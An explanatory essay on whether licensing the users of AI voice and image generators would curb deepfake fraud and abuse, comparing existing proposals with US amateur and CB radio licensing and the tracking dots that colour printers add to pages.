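# Would Licensing the Users of AI Voice and Image Generators Reduce Misuse?

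## What a user licence would be, and how it could reduce misuse

AI voice and image generators are programs that produce speech, pictures or video on request. A voice-cloning tool uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. An image generator makes a picture from a written description or alters a photograph the user supplies. Most people use these tools for ordinary purposes such as dubbing, illustration and advertising, but some use them to deceive or humiliate others. One proposed remedy is a user licence, which permits one verified person to use a tool. The issuer can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. The question is whether licensing would prevent much misuse or mostly move it to other tools, and how much it would burden everyone else.

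The main misuses are fraud, sexual deepfakes and political deception. Ferrara (2024), in *GenAI Against Humanity*, describes a fraud in March 2019 in which a synthetic voice imitating the head of a German company persuaded the chief executive of its UK energy subsidiary to send $243,000. A sexual deepfake is a generated sexual image or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, report that more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made such images of them. They also describe a January 2024 phone call in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November.

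### The parts of a licence

"Licence" can refer to several measures that a government or company could adopt separately. An eligibility test decides who may have access, based on an exam, age, criminal record or professional need. Identity verification checks that an account belongs to a real person, usually through a document, phone number, payment card or face scan. A register lists licence holders and may keep their names sealed until an investigator meets set conditions. Traceability means that generated content can be linked to the account or person that made it. Revocation withdraws a user's permission to use the generator.

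A service can have some of these parts without the others. It can know who its customers are but be unable to tell which of them made a given clip, or it can trace a clip to an account opened with a throwaway email address by someone it cannot identify.

Two other arrangements are also called licences but work differently. The first is a software licence that forbids certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers include such prohibitions in the terms on which they release their work, and notes that the owner has to enforce them by suing. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Of the nearly 650,000 that carried any licence, 12.1% had one with use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source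 licence. They describe tools for tracking whether users obey the restrictions as "severely lacking".

Companies also prohibit some uses in their terms of service. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct prohibitions in the policies of 30 developers. For example, ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, forbids customers to trick people into giving up passwords. Klyman expects such policies to restrain corporate users, who worry about lawsuits, but doubts that they change what the average individual does. That seems right, since an anonymous user loses nothing by agreeing to a rule. Hugging Face goes further by letting uploaders require contact details before a download, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes, but contact details alone do not establish a person's identity.

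The other arrangement is to license the developer. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that only licensed companies should work on language models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes a version where a provider must demonstrate enough fairness and accuracy before entering the market. Critics object that these plans enrich established companies, an argument made in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. More important here, a licensed developer could still sell to anonymous customers.

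### Who has proposed licensing users

Very few people have proposed licensing the users of AI. The most explicit proposal is *The AI Driver's Licence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Users of advanced AI would have to show valid ID and take an online course and exam, five to twelve hours in all. Independent organisations would issue the licence under an international standard, and companies would have to check that each customer held one. *The AI Driver's Licence* rejects background checks on the grounds that they would add cost and delay. The scheme covers only systems in the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act. That class is built around uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, so most voice and image generators would fall outside the licence as drafted.

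The closest legislation to a user licence is a bill in the New York State Assembly (2025). Anyone who wanted to use a realistic image, audio, video or text generator would have to open an account and affirm, under penalty of perjury, their name, address and a list of promises about harmful content. The operator would have thirty days to send a copy of each oath to the state's attorney general, and would pay at least $3,000 for each one it knowingly failed to send. Yet the bill does not require anyone to check the name, and it contains no procedure for taking access away. Fraudsters would presumably be willing to give false details. As of March 2026, the bill's latest step was a referral to committee that January, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *A 1342*. An earlier version, New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8105A* (2023), got no further.

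In September 2025, an Indian parliamentary committee suggested that ministries explore whether licensing AI content creators was feasible (PRS Legislative Research, *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News*). By August 2026, the responsible ministry had responded with draft rules on labels and metadata. The Week's account (2026) mentions no plan for a licence.

Miotti and Wasil, who wrote for the campaign group Control AI, would make firms that offer models or rent out computing power liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to monitor users, detect those making deepfakes and shut out malicious ones. The steps they list include verifying accounts and being able to withdraw access. Their plan is based on banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are and watch their transactions. No government office would issue a licence, but companies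 afraid of lawsuits might well set up something close to a licensing system.

Several other writers apply the banking model to AI systems with dangerous technical knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers vet people who seek capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that an AI system refuse sensitive biology questions by default. To get answers, users would need to pass an ID check for moderate-risk questions and hold a biosafety certificate for high-risk ones.

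OpenAI already runs a scheme of this type for cybersecurity, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). Individual applicants go through a government ID check, and since September members must also use a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The company considers identity, risk and intended use, and approval is "not automatic", according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that higher levels of verification give users access to more powerful capabilities. The scheme is effectively a user licence, though a private company issues it and it does not cover voices or images.

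| Scheme | Eligibility test | Identity verification | Register | Traceability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Driver's Licence* | Course and exam | Valid ID | Possible | Not specified | Not specified |
| Bill in the New York State Assembly | None | None; name and address under oath | Attorney general receives oaths | None | None |
| Miotti and Wasil | None | Verified account | None | Provider monitors and logs use | Provider withdraws access |
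| Cyber scheme of OpenAI | Review of applicant and purpose | Government ID | Company's list of members | Not specified | Return to ordinary access |

Legislators have mostly chosen measures other than licensing users. Denmark's government moved in October 2026 to ban the sharing of lifelike imitations of a person without consent, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). In the United States, the AI Labeling Act would make providers mark generated content, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*. China, the large exception, has real-name registration for users of AI services.

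### Four ways a licence could work

A licence could keep some people from getting access. Screening works when likely offenders differ from everyone else in a way that a test can detect. Age is one such difference, and a strictly enforced minimum of 18 would keep most high-school pupils off a covered service. Intent is much harder to test for. A fraudster could complete a twelve-hour course on AI ethics, and one with no convictions would also pass a background check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses the burden of verification itself, which bad actors would have to get around. Casual offenders may give up at that point, but a gang with a supply of stolen documents probably won't.

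People who do get access may hold back from misuse because the service knows who they are. In the simplest model of deterrence, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with p × F, where p is the chance of being caught, as the offender sees it, and F is the penalty. Doubling p then deters as much as doubling F. Criminologists have mostly found, however, that a higher perceived chance of being caught deters fairly consistently, while a longer sentence adds little, partly because offenders often don't know the sentence and partly because most of it is years away. Most of this research concerns policing and prison, so applying it to someone cloning voices at home is an inference.

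If the inference holds, it favours licensing over harsher penalties. A US Senate bill, S.3982, would increase the punishment by creating federal criminal penalties for fraud with synthetic media, according to Mobile ID World's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Takes Aim at AI Voice Cloning and Deepfake Fraud*. A user licence would leave the punishment unchanged but raise the chance of being caught, and users would see that the risk had risen because they would have to give their names at sign-up.

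But a licence improves only some of the steps that determine p, the chance of punishment. Someone has to notice the fake and report it. An investigator has to connect it with a tool, then use the tool's records to find the account and the person behind it. Then a police force with jurisdiction over that person has to act. If the police pursue one case in ten, even a perfect register cannot raise p above one in ten.

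Catching offenders is worthwhile even when the threat of being caught deterred nobody. In the New Jersey case, the victims reportedly did not know who had made the images. Identity checks help here only if the output can also be traced to the user who made it. With only a register, such as the New York attorney general's collection of oaths, investigators would have a very long list of suspects. Wybitul sees deterrence and audit trails for investigators as the main purposes of basic ID checks.

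Finally, a licence could block repeat offenders. In January 2024 more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, circulated on social media, some of them promoting a fake investment scheme. Miotti and Wasil note that the group responsible had been caught in a separate deepfake scam months before. An ordinary account ban would not have slowed such a group for long, because a new account takes minutes to open. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a ban tied to a verified person is harder to evade. But a group can still have another member sign up.

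### Hosted services and open-weight models

All four mechanisms depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model. On a hosted service, the model runs on a company's computers, and the company can check, log and block its users. For example, Miotti and Wasil write that OpenAI, which offered the image generator DALL-E through accounts, could limit the number of requests, filter them, look for patterns of abuse and withdraw access from one user or all of them.

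An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run privately. DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that users install on their own machines, is much the same for a regulator, because its makers cannot see what users do with it or take it back. Klyman adds that when developers attach use restrictions to open-weight models, those restrictions rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model at all.

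Miotti and Wasil would also make developers liable, so that malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through interfaces that a company controls. But they write that downloaded software cannot be withdrawn, and they accept that some people run models on their own hardware. Liability might well discourage companies from releasing new models for download, but it would not remove existing copies, and checks on rented computing power would miss anyone with a good enough graphics card at home. The New York bill treats the platform that hosts open code as the operator, so users would have to swear an oath before downloading a model from the platform, but not before getting a copy from another user.

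### From misuse stopped to misuse prevented

Misuse that moves to another tool or site when one is restricted goes by the name of displacement. A short formula allows for it:

net reduction = s × d × (1 − m)

Here s is the share of all misuse that happens on covered services, d is the share of that misuse the licence stops there, and m is the share of the stopped misuse that moves to uncovered tools.

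Suppose, using invented numbers, that s = 0.5, d = 0.6 and m = 0.5. Out of 100 incidents, 50 would have happened on covered services. The licence stops 30 of these, but 15 of the 30 happen anyway on other tools, so the net reduction is 15%. If s is instead 0.9 and m is 0.1, with d unchanged, the licence stops 54 incidents, about 5 of them move to other tools, and the net reduction is about 49%.

The value of d is the same in both cases. A company that ran the only covered service could truthfully report a 60% fall in misuse on its own system in either case, but total misuse would fall by 15% in one and 49% in the other. With s and m at 0.5, even a licence that stopped all misuse on covered services would reduce total misuse by only 25%.

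The formula treats the three quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. A stricter licence should raise d, but it also gives people more reason to leave, so m may rise too. And s can fall over time as people who expect trouble start out on uncovered tools. The formula also counts every incident equally. If someone moves to a tool with no filters and makes more or worse material there, the true figure is lower than the formula's. If the uncovered tool produces a less convincing voice, the harm may fall even though the number of attempts does not.

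The formula leaves out lawful users. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 a person, so checking ten million users would cost less than $20 million. It would also create records linking ten million names to what those people asked a generator to make, and Wybitul acknowledges that such records could be leaked or used for surveillance. The expense and the risks would be the same whether m is 0.1 or 0.9.

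## Amateur radio licences and the abandoned licence for CB radio

The United States has licensed the users of two kinds of personal radio, with very different results. Amateur radio, a hobby whose members talk to one another and experiment with transmitters, still has a licence, with more than 700,000 holders. Citizens Band (CB), a short-range service for the general public, had one until the government abandoned it in 1983. Users of both services own their transmitters and can transmit without going through a company, so in that respect a radio is more like an open-weight model than a hosted service.

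### How the amateur licence works

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, issues the amateur licence. The current rules are in *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

To get a Technician licence, the entry class, a newcomer must answer at least 26 of 35 questions correctly on a written exam. The General class requires a second exam with the same length and pass mark, and Amateur Extra requires a third, with a pass mark of 37 out of 50. Each higher class carries wider operating privileges. The questions come from published pools at least ten times as long as the exam, so a diligent applicant can study every one beforehand. Teams of at least three unpaid amateurs run the exams. They may not examine their own relatives, and nobody whose licence the FCC has ever suspended or revoked can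 be an examiner. The FCC can order a licence holder to resit an exam, and cancel the licence of anyone who fails or does not attend.

The FCC then gives the new licensee a unique call sign and enters it in a database. The licence must show the holder's correct name, postal address and email address. Amateurs must transmit their call sign at the end of each conversation and at least every ten minutes during it. Since the FCC publishes its licence data, a listener who hears a call sign can look up the holder's name without asking a court or a company.

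Part 97 also bans false identification, messages intended to facilitate a crime and, with a few exceptions such as satellite telemetry, messages encoded to obscure their meaning. The ban on coded messages matters most for the comparison with AI, because it means that amateurs cannot talk privately on the air and anyone with a receiver can check what they are doing.

A licence normally lasts ten years. Someone who lets it lapse has two more years to renew, but may not transmit in the meantime. The FCC can revoke a licence for misconduct, or because its emails to the holder bounce. Revocation is harder to get round than an ordinary account ban, since other amateurs are also forbidden to let the banned person talk over their stations.

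There were 735,304 individual amateur licences on 10 April 2026, just under half of them Technician, according to *FCC License Counts* (2026) from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of radio amateurs. The total is about 3% below the 755,430 in ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019). The number of living, reachable amateurs is probably lower. *U. S. Amateur Radio Data* reports that in August 2016 someone posted letters to 238 operators whom the FCC listed as active, and 62 of the letters came back. Most of those 62 operators had probably died. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that a register goes out of date even when its members must keep their details current.

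### How the FCC catches offenders

Amateurs help enforce the rules. The U.S. Congress's *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* (1982) allows the FCC to recruit and train licensed amateurs as unpaid monitors. They may listen for improper transmissions, pass evidence to the FCC and send advisory notices to apparent offenders, but they cannot punish anyone.

The FCC decides the punishment, which can be heavy for a hobbyist. Its *Amateur* page lists a $25,000 fine on a California operator for malicious interference and a proposed $24,000 fine against another person, Philip J. Beaudet. These cases show that the FCC can find an offender and is willing to act, but not how many offenders it misses, which is what a would-be offender cares about.

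Investigators can trace a transmitter equally well whether or not its operator has a licence. A directional antenna shows which way a signal is coming from, and bearings taken from two places cross at the source. In the 1970s, FCC teams did this from vehicles. Auditors who went along saw them take as long as 60 minutes to locate a single violator, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Amateurs would therefore be fairly easy to trace even without the register. The call sign mainly saves investigators time, and only when the operator is honest enough to give it.

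ARRL has agreed with the FCC that there are "many recent instances" of unlicensed people transmitting in amateur bands on modified CB sets. Call signs are also easy to steal, because nothing ties them to their owners' voices or equipment. In 2009 an amateur named Eric Hilding complained that somebody was posting abuse online under the call signs of well-known operators, and petitioned the FCC to ban the practice. ARRL's *FCC Denies Petitions on Call Sign Usage, Expanded Privileges* (2010) reports the FCC's reply that its Part 97 rules govern only amateur radio and already prohibit false identification there. An identifier that anyone can copy may lead investigators to an innocent person, which would be a serious defect in a scheme for tracing deepfakes.

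### How the CB licence failed

The FCC created a citizens' radio service in 1945, but it stayed small until 1958, when the agency opened frequencies that suited cheaper equipment. The CB licence was little more than a registration form. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio, and by 1975 an FCC examiner spent about two minutes on each application. That year the FCC cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4, partly because it hoped unlicensed users would sign up.

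CB then became a craze. GAO counted 1.5 million licences in June 1975, up from 1.1 million six months earlier, and the FCC estimated that these licences covered almost 6 million transmitters. Applications reached 200,000 a month in 1975 and totalled 4.8 million in 1976, according to the magazine article *Rebel Convoys*. The encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio* puts the number of enthusiasts at 20 million by 1977.

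The FCC could not keep up with applications for CB licences. The White House aide Lynn May (1976) told a colleague in *Citizen Band Radio* that buyers had been waiting months for a licence until the FCC introduced temporary permits that came with the radio. The FCC commissioner Quello (1976) explained that a new operator could start transmitting as soon as the application was in the post. He also said the FCC was holding between 5,000 and 6,000 paid-for items that the post office had returned, some because of a wrong address. By then the licence screened out hardly anyone, and the register contained people the FCC could not reach.

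Many CB users never applied for a licence. *Rebel Convoys* says that no more than half had one. When FCC officials inspected trucks with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed, though GAO warned that no reliable national figure existed. Licensed users broke the rules too. In fiscal year 1974 the FCC cited about 9,600 violations, and the most common, at 25%, was failing to give a call sign. Many operators used invented names such as Silver Fox or Mule Skinner. The number of citations understates the problem, because the FCC often heard a violation but could not identify the station.

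The chance of punishment was tiny. The FCC had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four. It imposed 1,159 fines in fiscal year 1974, or about one for every thousand licences. For most offences it cut the standard $100 fine to $25, and over three years it collected $105,902 of the $488,000 it had imposed. In the p × F model of deterrence, both the probability of punishment (p) and the size of the fine (F) were close to zero. The craze lowered p further because the number of violators grew while the number of teams did not. If twice as many people break a rule and the teams catch the same number as before, each offender's risk halves, which encourages more people to break it.

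The law made things worse, because the FCC could fine only people who held a licence. Unlicensed operators normally got a warning letter, and only the most serious cases went to prosecutors. So buying a licence exposed a CB user to fines that an unlicensed neighbour would escape for the same offence. The FCC asked Congress to close this gap. The New York bill on AI generators has a somewhat similar weakness, since only a person who swears the oath can commit perjury.

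The FCC's monitoring didn't help the police much either. Of 45 states that answered GAO's questions, 42 reported that people used CB to help break laws or avoid the police. Most of this was truckers warning one another about speed traps and weighing stations. Pennsylvania's state police asked the FCC in 1973 to identify the truckers, but federal law on the secrecy of communications barred the FCC from disclosing conversations it had monitored. The FCC took its own action in 1974, which led to 29 truckers being convicted of breaking CB rules. In Columbus, Ohio, an operator hit an FCC inspector who had told him he was breaking the rules, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

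Law-abiding users paid for a licence but still had to use crowded channels. GAO surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire and received 339 usable replies. Of the businesses that answered the relevant questions, 62% said they got through on the first attempt half the time or less, and 31% did not plan to renew.

One remedy under study in 1975 was a transmitter that would send an identifying code automatically, so users would not have to give their call signs themselves. The FCC could not refit the sets already in use, so it estimated that six to eight years would pass before most transmitters had the feature. It also expected that someone would have to register each set and re-register it after every sale, and that some owners would tamper with theirs. Makers of AI generators who want to put hidden identifiers in their output face much the same problems.

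In September 1982, Congress allowed the FCC to drop individual CB licences, and the agency did so the following year. The FCC considered the licence worth little compared with the cost of administering it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*. Ending it would save more than $360,000 a year. That is a small sum for a federal agency, which suggests that the FCC saw very little benefit in the licence. Officials denied that CB's fading popularity had influenced the decision. Still, the craze was over by then, so comparing complaints before and after 1983 would reveal little about the licence's effect.

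CB radio kept its rules after the FCC dropped the licence. According to the FCC, almost anyone of any age may now use it without a licence, except foreign governments, federal agencies and people under a current cease-and-desist order. The FCC thus replaced its list of licensed users with a much shorter list of exclusions. Enforcement remained a concern, and in 2000 Congress took up a bill to let state and local governments enforce some of the equipment rules, as reported in the Congressional Record's *Regulations on Use of Citizens Band Radio Equipment*.

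The FCC later ran into the same trouble with handheld radios that combined a licensed service, GMRS, with an unlicensed one, FRS. Many buyers never got the licence. According to ARRL's *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB*, the FCC attributed much of this to shops selling the radios in large quantities to people who did not know about the requirement or did not understand it. It responded by phasing out most of the combined radios and allowing more power on the unlicensed ones. If a mass-market AI tool required a licence, many users would probably also break the rule because they did not know about it or understand it.

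### What carries over to an image generator

Amateurs and CB users differed in much more than their licences, so comparing them doesn't show that a demanding licence works and an easy one doesn't. Amateurs had chosen a technical hobby and were willing to study for it, while CB users were a cross-section of the public with an inexpensive device. An exam may improve people's conduct, or it may only select people who would have behaved well anyway. Measurements by the FCC don't help settle the question. The agency judged its enforcement teams by comparing violations before and after a visit, but it often took the second measurement on a Sunday evening, when people use CB differently. GAO called the method "questionable".

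The conditions that make amateur radio easy to police are also mostly missing when someone runs an image generator on a home computer. Authorities can locate a transmitter whenever it is in use, but a private generator emits no signal to trace, and its pictures may appear months later on a site unconnected with the computer that made them. Amateurs must also communicate openly, whereas only the user sees what goes into a private generator or comes out of it. A company that hosts a generator can monitor its use, but users then give up the same privacy that amateurs gave up when they took the licence.

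Radio users also share spectrum, so an operator who misbehaves disturbs other users immediately. The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations in fiscal year 1975, many of them presumably from people whose conversations or television reception had been interrupted. A deepfake does not interfere with other people's use of an image generator, so they have no selfish reason to report it. The victim is usually someone who does not use the generator and may not know for some time that the image exists.

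The case for volunteer monitors is weaker for AI than for amateur radio. Amateurs look after their bands because they want to keep using them, and they can hear what other users transmit. The 1982 Act allowed the FCC to recruit CB users as monitors on the same terms as amateurs, so legal authority alone does not explain why amateur radio kept its licence and CB lost it. For AI, the closest equivalent of a radio club is an online forum where people swap models and techniques, and some of those forums exist to help members make sexual deepfakes.

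People also need a reason to get a licence. Amateur radio operators need others to answer them, and those others expect a call sign and can look it up. People can use an image generator alone, but a company could attract them to a licence by reserving its best model for licensed users, as long as the free alternatives were clearly worse. CB users had no such incentive, because an unlicensed set worked as well as a licensed one.

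A hosted service could at least prevent people from ignoring a licence requirement, as many CB users did. The FCC had no way to stop an unlicensed owner's radio from working, but a company can refuse to generate anything for an unverified account. People who dislike the requirement would have to comply, lie or go elsewhere.

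## Tracking dots in colour printers

Since the 1980s, many colour copiers and laser printers have printed tiny yellow dots on every colour page that encode the machine's serial number and often the date and time. Manufacturers started doing this early enough to avoid the FCC's problem with CB sets already in use. Anyone can buy such a printer without passing a test or proving who they are, and nobody can revoke their permission to use it. The dots therefore make pages traceable without the other parts of a user licence.

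### What the dots record

The dots are about 0.1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. They are yellow, which makes them hard to see on white paper, but they look black under blue light. The pattern repeats across the whole page, including the blank parts, so investigators can often read it from a fragment.

Layouts differ between manufacturers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the one used by Xerox's DocuColor machines. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, each repeat of the pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. Seven of the rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and adding up the values of the dots in a column gives a number. The serial number takes up to four columns, with two digits in each, so 00654321 becomes 00, 65, 43 and 21. To record 65, the printer puts one dot each in the 64 and 1 rows. Other columns hold the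 date and time.

The top row and the leftmost column are used to check for errors. The printer adds a dot there wherever a column or row would otherwise have an even number of dots. The column for 65 has two dots, for example, so it gets a third at the top. If a smudge hides one dot, one row and one column will have an even number, and the missing dot is where they cross.

Nothing in the grid identifies the person who used the printer.

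### From a banknote to a suspect

In a 2004 article reprinted by IT World Canada as *Colour laser printer technology used to track documents*, US Secret Service counterfeiting specialist Lorelei Pagano described how the agency traces forged notes. The agency works out the printer's brand and serial number from the note and then contacts the manufacturer. Some manufacturers, including Xerox, keep a customer database and share what they find.

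If the manufacturer does not know the buyer, investigators can trace the printer through the supply chain. Canon could tell Dutch police which country and dealer had received a printer, and the dealer could direct them to the shop that sold it, according to a 2004 article reposted by Indymedia UK (2005).

Attempts to trace a page to a person can easily fail. The retailer may have no record of a cash sale, or the buyer may have resold the printer. Many printers also have more than one user. EFF collected its early samples at copy shops in San Francisco, most of them branches of FedEx Kinko's, where any customer could print. A page from one of those machines would give the police an address and perhaps a time, but they would still need a payment record, camera footage or a witness to identify the customer. The dots are probably more useful once the police have a suspect, because officers can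 then compare the dots from his printer with those on forged notes already in evidence.

The dots are at least harder to fake than an amateur's call sign. Peter Crean, a researcher at Xerox, said that a chip close to the laser adds them just before printing. He said that "standard mischief won't get you around it" and that anyone who tried to disable the chip would probably break the printer.

### How the public found out

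According to Crean, Xerox developed its code in the mid-1980s because several countries were uneasy about letting it sell colour copiers that could reproduce banknotes. Canon introduced its own code around the same time.

The companies did not advertise the codes, but they did not keep them completely secret. *Canon copiers* (1993), a message to an internet mailing list, recounts a phone call to a Canon dealer, who said that all the company's colour copiers had always marked their output with a serial number. A 1999 report reposted in the Fun_People Archive describes hidden codes as common knowledge in the industry, though outsiders often took them for an urban legend.

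Most people first heard of the dots in October 2004, when Dutch journalists reported that the police were using them. According to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), anonymous sources said the railway police were investigating a gang that might be forging train tickets. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the government to list the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy.

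EFF then asked its supporters to send in test prints, and in October 2005 it announced it had decoded the DocuColor pattern. The Secret Service admitted that the codes were part of a deal with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. EFF also requested records from ten federal agencies, and in December 2008 the bureau that prints American banknotes released some. EFF later said documents it had obtained suggested a secret agreement between governments and all the major manufacturers, but it did not treat this as proven.

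Schneier, in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, quotes the summary of a 2014 paper, which says that no law or regulation requires manufacturers to track users in this way.

The arrangement nevertheless covers most of the market. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) reports that "nearly all modern colour laser printers" add dots. The team, at TU Dresden, examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, covering 106 models from 18 manufacturers, and found four encoding schemes. Most of the companies they contacted declined to comment, according to the university's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018).

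EDRi's article suggests the dots spread so widely partly because only a handful of companies, including Canon, Toshiba and Ricoh, made the print engines inside machines that many brands sold. A government that persuaded those companies could reach most buyers. AI developers would be harder to coordinate, since there are more of them and some release models that users can alter.

### Did the dots reduce counterfeiting?

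Counterfeiters took up digital equipment in large numbers after the dots appeared. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) values the notes made on office copiers at $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and between $6 million and $8 million in 1992. The council's *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. The starting figure is uncertain, because the Boston Fed's *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier* puts the 1995 share at 10%, but the share clearly rose. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that digital equipment accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeit money recovered in the country in the previous fiscal year.

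This growth does not show that the dots failed. Colour printers were becoming much cheaper and more common, and counterfeiting might have grown faster without the dots. It is more informative to separate the machines known to carry dots from the rest. Colour laser printers and most colour copiers use a process called electrophotography, and these are the machines on which researchers have found dots. Inkjet printers work differently and are not generally known to print them. The Secret Service gave the National Research Council these figures for forged notes that people passed in the United States in fiscal year 2005:

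| How the notes were made | Value passed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printing | $29.2 million | 52% |
| Electrophotography (laser printers and copiers) | $2.2 million | 4% |
| Offset press | $23.5 million | 42% |
| Intaglio press (engraved plates) | $1.4 million | 2% |

In 2005 inkjets accounted for 93% of the value of digital fakes, more than 13 times the share of lasers and copiers. Price is a simpler explanation for this gap than counterfeiters avoiding lasers because of the dots. In 1993 the National Research Council expected a colour inkjet to cost $1,000 or less by 1995 and a colour laser $4,000 to $5,000. It thought inkjets might make up as much as 95% of new printers. Comparing an old forecast with later crime figures is crude, but the two percentages are about as close as one would expect if counterfeiters used whatever printer they had at home. The Royal Canadian Mounted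 Police found a similar pattern in Canada, where inkjets were the most common method and colour copiers produced less than 10% of forged notes. A good used colour copier there cost about $35,000.

The secrecy also makes deterrence unlikely in the early years, because a code that people have never heard of cannot raise p, their perceived chance of being caught. According to the National Research Council, the typical hobbyist counterfeiter was about 18, worked alone and made only a few notes at a time. In its 2006 report, the council suggested discouraging this group by publicising the Secret Service's conviction rate, which was above 90%. The agency could not have used the dots as a warning without revealing them.

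The dots may still have helped catch people. They seem well suited to tracing small-scale counterfeiters, whom the National Research Council's 1993 report called "virtually impossible to track" because they left no pattern. Large gangs were easier to find, since they needed special equipment and printed in bulk. As home printing spread, the share of fakes that the Secret Service seized before anyone could spend them fell from 70% in 1995 to 26% in 2000, according to the Boston Fed. Having the printer's serial number on every forged note would have been very useful in those cases, but most of the cheap printers were inkjets.

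There seems to be no public count of the traces or convictions that came from the dots. A Dutch police spokesman said that the method had "proven to be successful in the past" but gave no details, and Pagano explained the procedure without saying how often it led to an arrest. The dots covered only about 4% of the value passed in 2005 (s in the displacement formula), so even perfect tracing could have removed only a small part of what remained. But that 4% is what was left after any deterrence. If the dots had earlier driven thousands of people from lasers to inkjets, s would be just as small, and much of the apparent success would be displacement.

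Other defences arrived in the same period, which makes the effect of the dots even harder to isolate. Some copiers and printers detect banknotes and block their reproduction, which can stop a casual counterfeiter before there is anything to trace. Machines with tracking codes did not always have this block. The Canon dealer said in 1993 that all the company's colour copiers printed serial numbers, but that two older models lacked the device to prevent currency copying.

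Banknotes also became harder to imitate, with watermarks, security strips and inks that change colour. Shops and banks bought machines to check them, and governments taught cashiers what to look for. The National Research Council reported that such teaching in Canada had greatly reduced the number of fakes cashiers accepted. It credited good design and strong enforcement for the dollar's low counterfeiting rate, about five notes per million. Its summary of anti-counterfeiting measures covers printer blocks, banknote features, police seizures, education and machine checks, but not tracking codes.

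### Uses beyond banknotes

Police were already using the dots for more than currency cases when the public learned of them, as the Dutch train tickets show. *Tracking dots in printers* (ohuiginn, 2016) quotes a larger European plan from 2003, for a centre at Europol, the EU's police agency, that would pool decoded printer patterns from member states. Codes that recorded only a serial number would have gone into a shared police database that also held personal data on people and companies connected with investigations.

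In the United States, limits on the use of the codes depended on promises. Xerox told EFF that it considered each Secret Service request individually and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, not when the document was a letter or pamphlet. Pagano said that the government used the codes only to investigate crimes. But EFF pointed out that no law stopped Xerox or the government from changing its practice. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that such promises meant little without a statute and that manufacturers should at least tell their customers about the codes. His objection would also apply to a code hidden in AI output, or to sealed identity records that a company promised not to open.

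EFF worried most about people who print political material anonymously. In *Privacy worries?*, a 2005 newspaper column, Bray doubted that American police would bother to examine ordinary pages, since a document's source is usually obvious. He thought the danger was greater in repressive countries, and gave the example of a secret church in Cuba that prints religious tracts on an office laser printer. The police would need only one copy to find the office. A Secret Service spokesman told Bray that only people involved in illegal activity had anything to fear, but in the Cuban example, printing the tracts could itself be illegal.

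The dots' role is less clear in the best-known case involving a journalist's source. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a classified report to The Intercept, a news site. The published copy still had its dots, and the security firm Errata Security showed that they recorded when the copy was printed and on which device. TU Dresden says that the dots reportedly led to Winner's identification and conviction, while Sophos News (2018) says only that they may have been one of many clues.

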